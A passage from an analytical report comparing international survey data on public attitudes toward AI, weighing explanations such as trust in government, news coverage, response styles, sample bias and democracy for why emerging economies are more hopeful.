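But the hopeful respondents in online surveys often have office jobs themselves. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in India, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Indian sample, 77% had a university education and 84% had white-collar jobs, compared with 65% to 71% in the three Western samples. If exposure to AI made people pessimistic, a sample like the Indian one should be more pessimistic than the Western ones.

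Singapore is a counter-example at the national level. Its economy depends heavily on finance and other office work, but Stanford HAI lists it with China, Indonesia and Thailand as a country with relatively positive expectations about jobs. People can also feel exposed to automation and still be hopeful. In UNDP's survey, half of respondents thought AI could automate their job, and six in ten expected it to have a positive effect on their employment.

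This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies compares how exposed each country's workforce is to AI with what its people think of the technology.

### Trust in government

People may fear a powerful technology less if they believe their government will control it. Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. The table compares the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI reports, which average 54%, with two other measures.

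| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Net trust in ChatGPT | Gen Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | not listed | 30% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 54.8 | 39% |
| Mexico | 67% | 47.8 | 33% |
| India | 65% | 72.5 | 40% |
| Poland | 61% | 21.3 | 31% |
| South Africa | 55% | 50.2 | 39% |
| Germany | 49% | 21.8 | 24% |
| Brazil | 48% | 55.5 | 23% |
| South Korea | 46% | 47.1 | 21% |
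| Canada | 40% | 3.0 | 27% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 11.2 | 30% |
| Japan | 32% | 21.0 | 12% |
| United States | 31% | 18.0 | 40% |

Across the 22 countries covered by both Stanford HAI and Laughlin, the correlation between trust in government to regulate AI and net trust in ChatGPT is about 0.68, which is strong for two different questions from two different polling companies. UNDP also found that people in developing countries were more confident that governments would use AI to improve people's lives.

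Gillespie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from individual answers. In their model, confidence in institutions and safeguards influenced trust in AI more than knowledge of AI, expected benefits or concern about risks did. But their measure of this confidence includes confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, which is so close to trusting AI that a strong link is unsurprising.

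There are clear exceptions. South Koreans trust ChatGPT about as much as Mexicans do, though far fewer South Koreans trust their government to regulate AI. Poles trust their government more than most Europeans do, but are no keener on ChatGPT than Germans are. It is also uncertain which attitude influences the other, because someone who considers AI harmless will find it easy to believe that the government can manage it.

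### News coverage

Readers might come to different conclusions about AI if Western newspapers write mostly about layoffs and deepfakes while newspapers elsewhere write about new clinics and national progress. Rice and Wu (2025) come closest to testing this in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, which uses Pew telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, carried out between December 2019 and March 2020. Opinion of AI varied only slightly with how often people saw science news and how well they thought the media covered science. However, the questions were about science in general, and nobody measured how the news had covered AI.

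The stronger argument for a media effect is that pessimism about AI is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, a pattern that shared headlines could produce. YouGov found these countries more negative about AI than Western Europe, which has similar incomes. In Laughlin's data, net trust in ChatGPT averages 9.7 across the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average elsewhere.

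But many Nigerians and Indians also read the news in English, and trust in ChatGPT is highest in their countries. Trust also rose by 4.6 points in the United Kingdom in the year to April 2026, while falling in the other three English-speaking countries. News coverage may well matter, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### Habits of answering

People and cultures differ in how they tend to answer survey questions, whatever the subject. These habits are called response styles. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement, perhaps out of politeness, and others avoid the ends of a scale. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements about AI, so a national habit of agreeing would look like excitement.

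A tendency to agree with survey statements would raise reported nervousness as well as excitement. In 2025 excitement was 27 points higher in Asia than in continental Europe, while nervousness was about the same. If Asians agree with every statement 10 points more often than Europeans do, the corrected gap in excitement is 17 points, but Asians are also about 10 points less nervous, so the total difference in mood is unchanged.

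Rice and Wu's data avoid this problem because Pew asked whether AI was good or bad for society, not whether people agreed with a statement. An average of 65.0% said it was good. In India, 84.5% did, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

A tendency to avoid strong answers may matter more in Japan. Only 12% of young Japanese called AI's dangers "very serious", the lowest share in the table above. In a separate survey, the Japanese were the most likely to say they didn't know how excited they were about AI companions. A pollster could check for this tendency by comparing AI with other problems on the same scale. If few Japanese call anything "very serious", the 12% doesn't show much about their views on AI in particular.

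### A survey in which the gap nearly disappears

The World Values Survey, an academic project, avoids many of the problems of online panels because it mostly interviews people in person. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed its answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted the countries into three groups using people's values and social position, but not their views on AI.

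| Countries | Favourable, among people with an opinion | Favourable, counting people who hadn't heard of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | about 54% |
| Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | about 50% |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | about 57% |

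The group that contains most of the African countries and all the Latin American ones was the least favourable. The mostly rich group ranks first in the last column, which is a rough calculation from the averages that Flanders and Nungsari give. Hope in poorer countries therefore partly reflects the views of only those people who have heard of AI.

This result is good evidence that online panels of well-off people exaggerate the gap, especially for Africa and Latin America. But it doesn't overturn the other results, because the survey left out Brazil, China, India and Mexico, and the averages don't show differences within each group. UNDP's telephone survey also suggests that some of the gap is real.

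Flanders and Nungsari also found that belief in the benefits of science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. This explains differences between individuals better than differences between countries. Of the three groups of countries, the one made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the least optimistic about science but had the most favourable view of AI.

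### Japan, Singapore and Poland

Region seems to matter more than income, because people in some rich Asian countries see AI more as people in poorer countries do than as Western Europeans do. In Rice and Wu's data, 82.7% of Singaporeans and 80.1% of Taiwanese thought AI was good for society, almost as many as in India. South Korea's trust in ChatGPT is also closer to Mexico's than to France's.

Japan fits neither pattern well. The Japanese trust ChatGPT about as much as Germans do, and few trust their government to regulate AI, only slightly more than the share of Americans who trust theirs. But 65% of Japanese told UNDP that they trusted AI, making Japan the exception among rich countries. The Japanese seem to have little fear of AI rather than high hopes for it.

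Poland counts as an emerging economy, yet its people trust ChatGPT about as much as Germans and Italians do. Across these countries, region seems to matter more than income. But region alone doesn't explain the difference between Singapore and Japan. One possible explanation is trust in government, which differs by 49 points between the two. Broad values are a less likely explanation, since Flanders and Nungsari put both countries in the same group as the United States.

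### Hope alongside fear

Many young people in some of the hopeful countries also worry about AI. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, reports that 40% of young people in both India and the United States considered the dangers of AI "very serious", the highest share in 33 markets. Indonesia and South Africa followed with 39%, while China had 13%. The figures cover only Generation Z respondents to an online survey in July and August 2025, so they don't describe all Indians or all Americans.

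Young Indians are as alarmed about AI as young Americans, but they also expect more good from it. Among people aged 18 to 29, net trust in ChatGPT was 70.5 in India and 12.9 in the United States. Across the 26 countries that GlobeScan and Laughlin both cover, the correlation between young people's trust in ChatGPT and the share who call AI's dangers very serious is only about 0.15. This matches the weak link between excitement and nervousness in the Ipsos results. Lower fear therefore doesn't explain why Indians are more hopeful.

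### Testing several explanations at once

Hopeful countries tend to be younger, poorer and less democratic, so it is hard to separate these explanations by comparing countries in pairs. Regression helps by estimating how opinion varies with one factor while holding others constant.

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, analyzed the national averages from the 47 Melbourne countries. When they controlled only for a democracy score from 0 to 10, the extra acceptance of AI in emerging economies fell by 35–40%. After they also controlled for sex, age, education, GDP per person and AI literacy, the remaining difference was small or statistically insignificant.

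Democracy itself had a weaker but still significant link with lower acceptance of AI after other factors were included. Each extra point on the democracy score went with acceptance that was 0.133 points lower on a seven-point scale without those factors, and 0.046 points lower with all of them. Democracy's link with trust in AI did not remain significant. Excluding China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates made little difference, and neither did using democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

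Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people whose governments don't explain their decisions get used to it, and so mind less when a machine's decisions are unexplained. A simpler possibility is that people in authoritarian countries are careful about what they tell pollsters, particularly where the government promotes AI.

The results don't prove that literacy, wealth and democracy produce the gap. The fullest version of the analysis has 12 factors and only 47 countries, about four per factor. GDP per person overlaps heavily with being an emerging economy, so adding it to the analysis would shrink the gap whatever the true cause. AI literacy is self-reported, and people who like AI may overrate their skill with it.

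Rice and Wu had far more data, on individuals, and found smaller effects. Trust in institutions, support for science, science news, education, age, sex and religiousness all had some association with opinion of AI, but together with differences between economies they explained only 14–19% of the variation. The economy people lived in accounted for 5–7%.

Confidence in institutions has the best support of the proposed explanations, because its link with hope about AI appears in both telephone and online surveys, and in comparisons of both individuals and countries. But Flanders and Nungsari found that confidence in government sometimes went with a less favourable view of AI once they took other attitudes into account. Familiarity with AI also has statistical support, but it could as easily be a result of hope as a cause. Better-off samples explain part of the measured gap, and young populations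 explain little of it. The explanations involving economic growth, office jobs and news coverage are plausible guesses that nobody has tested properly across countries.
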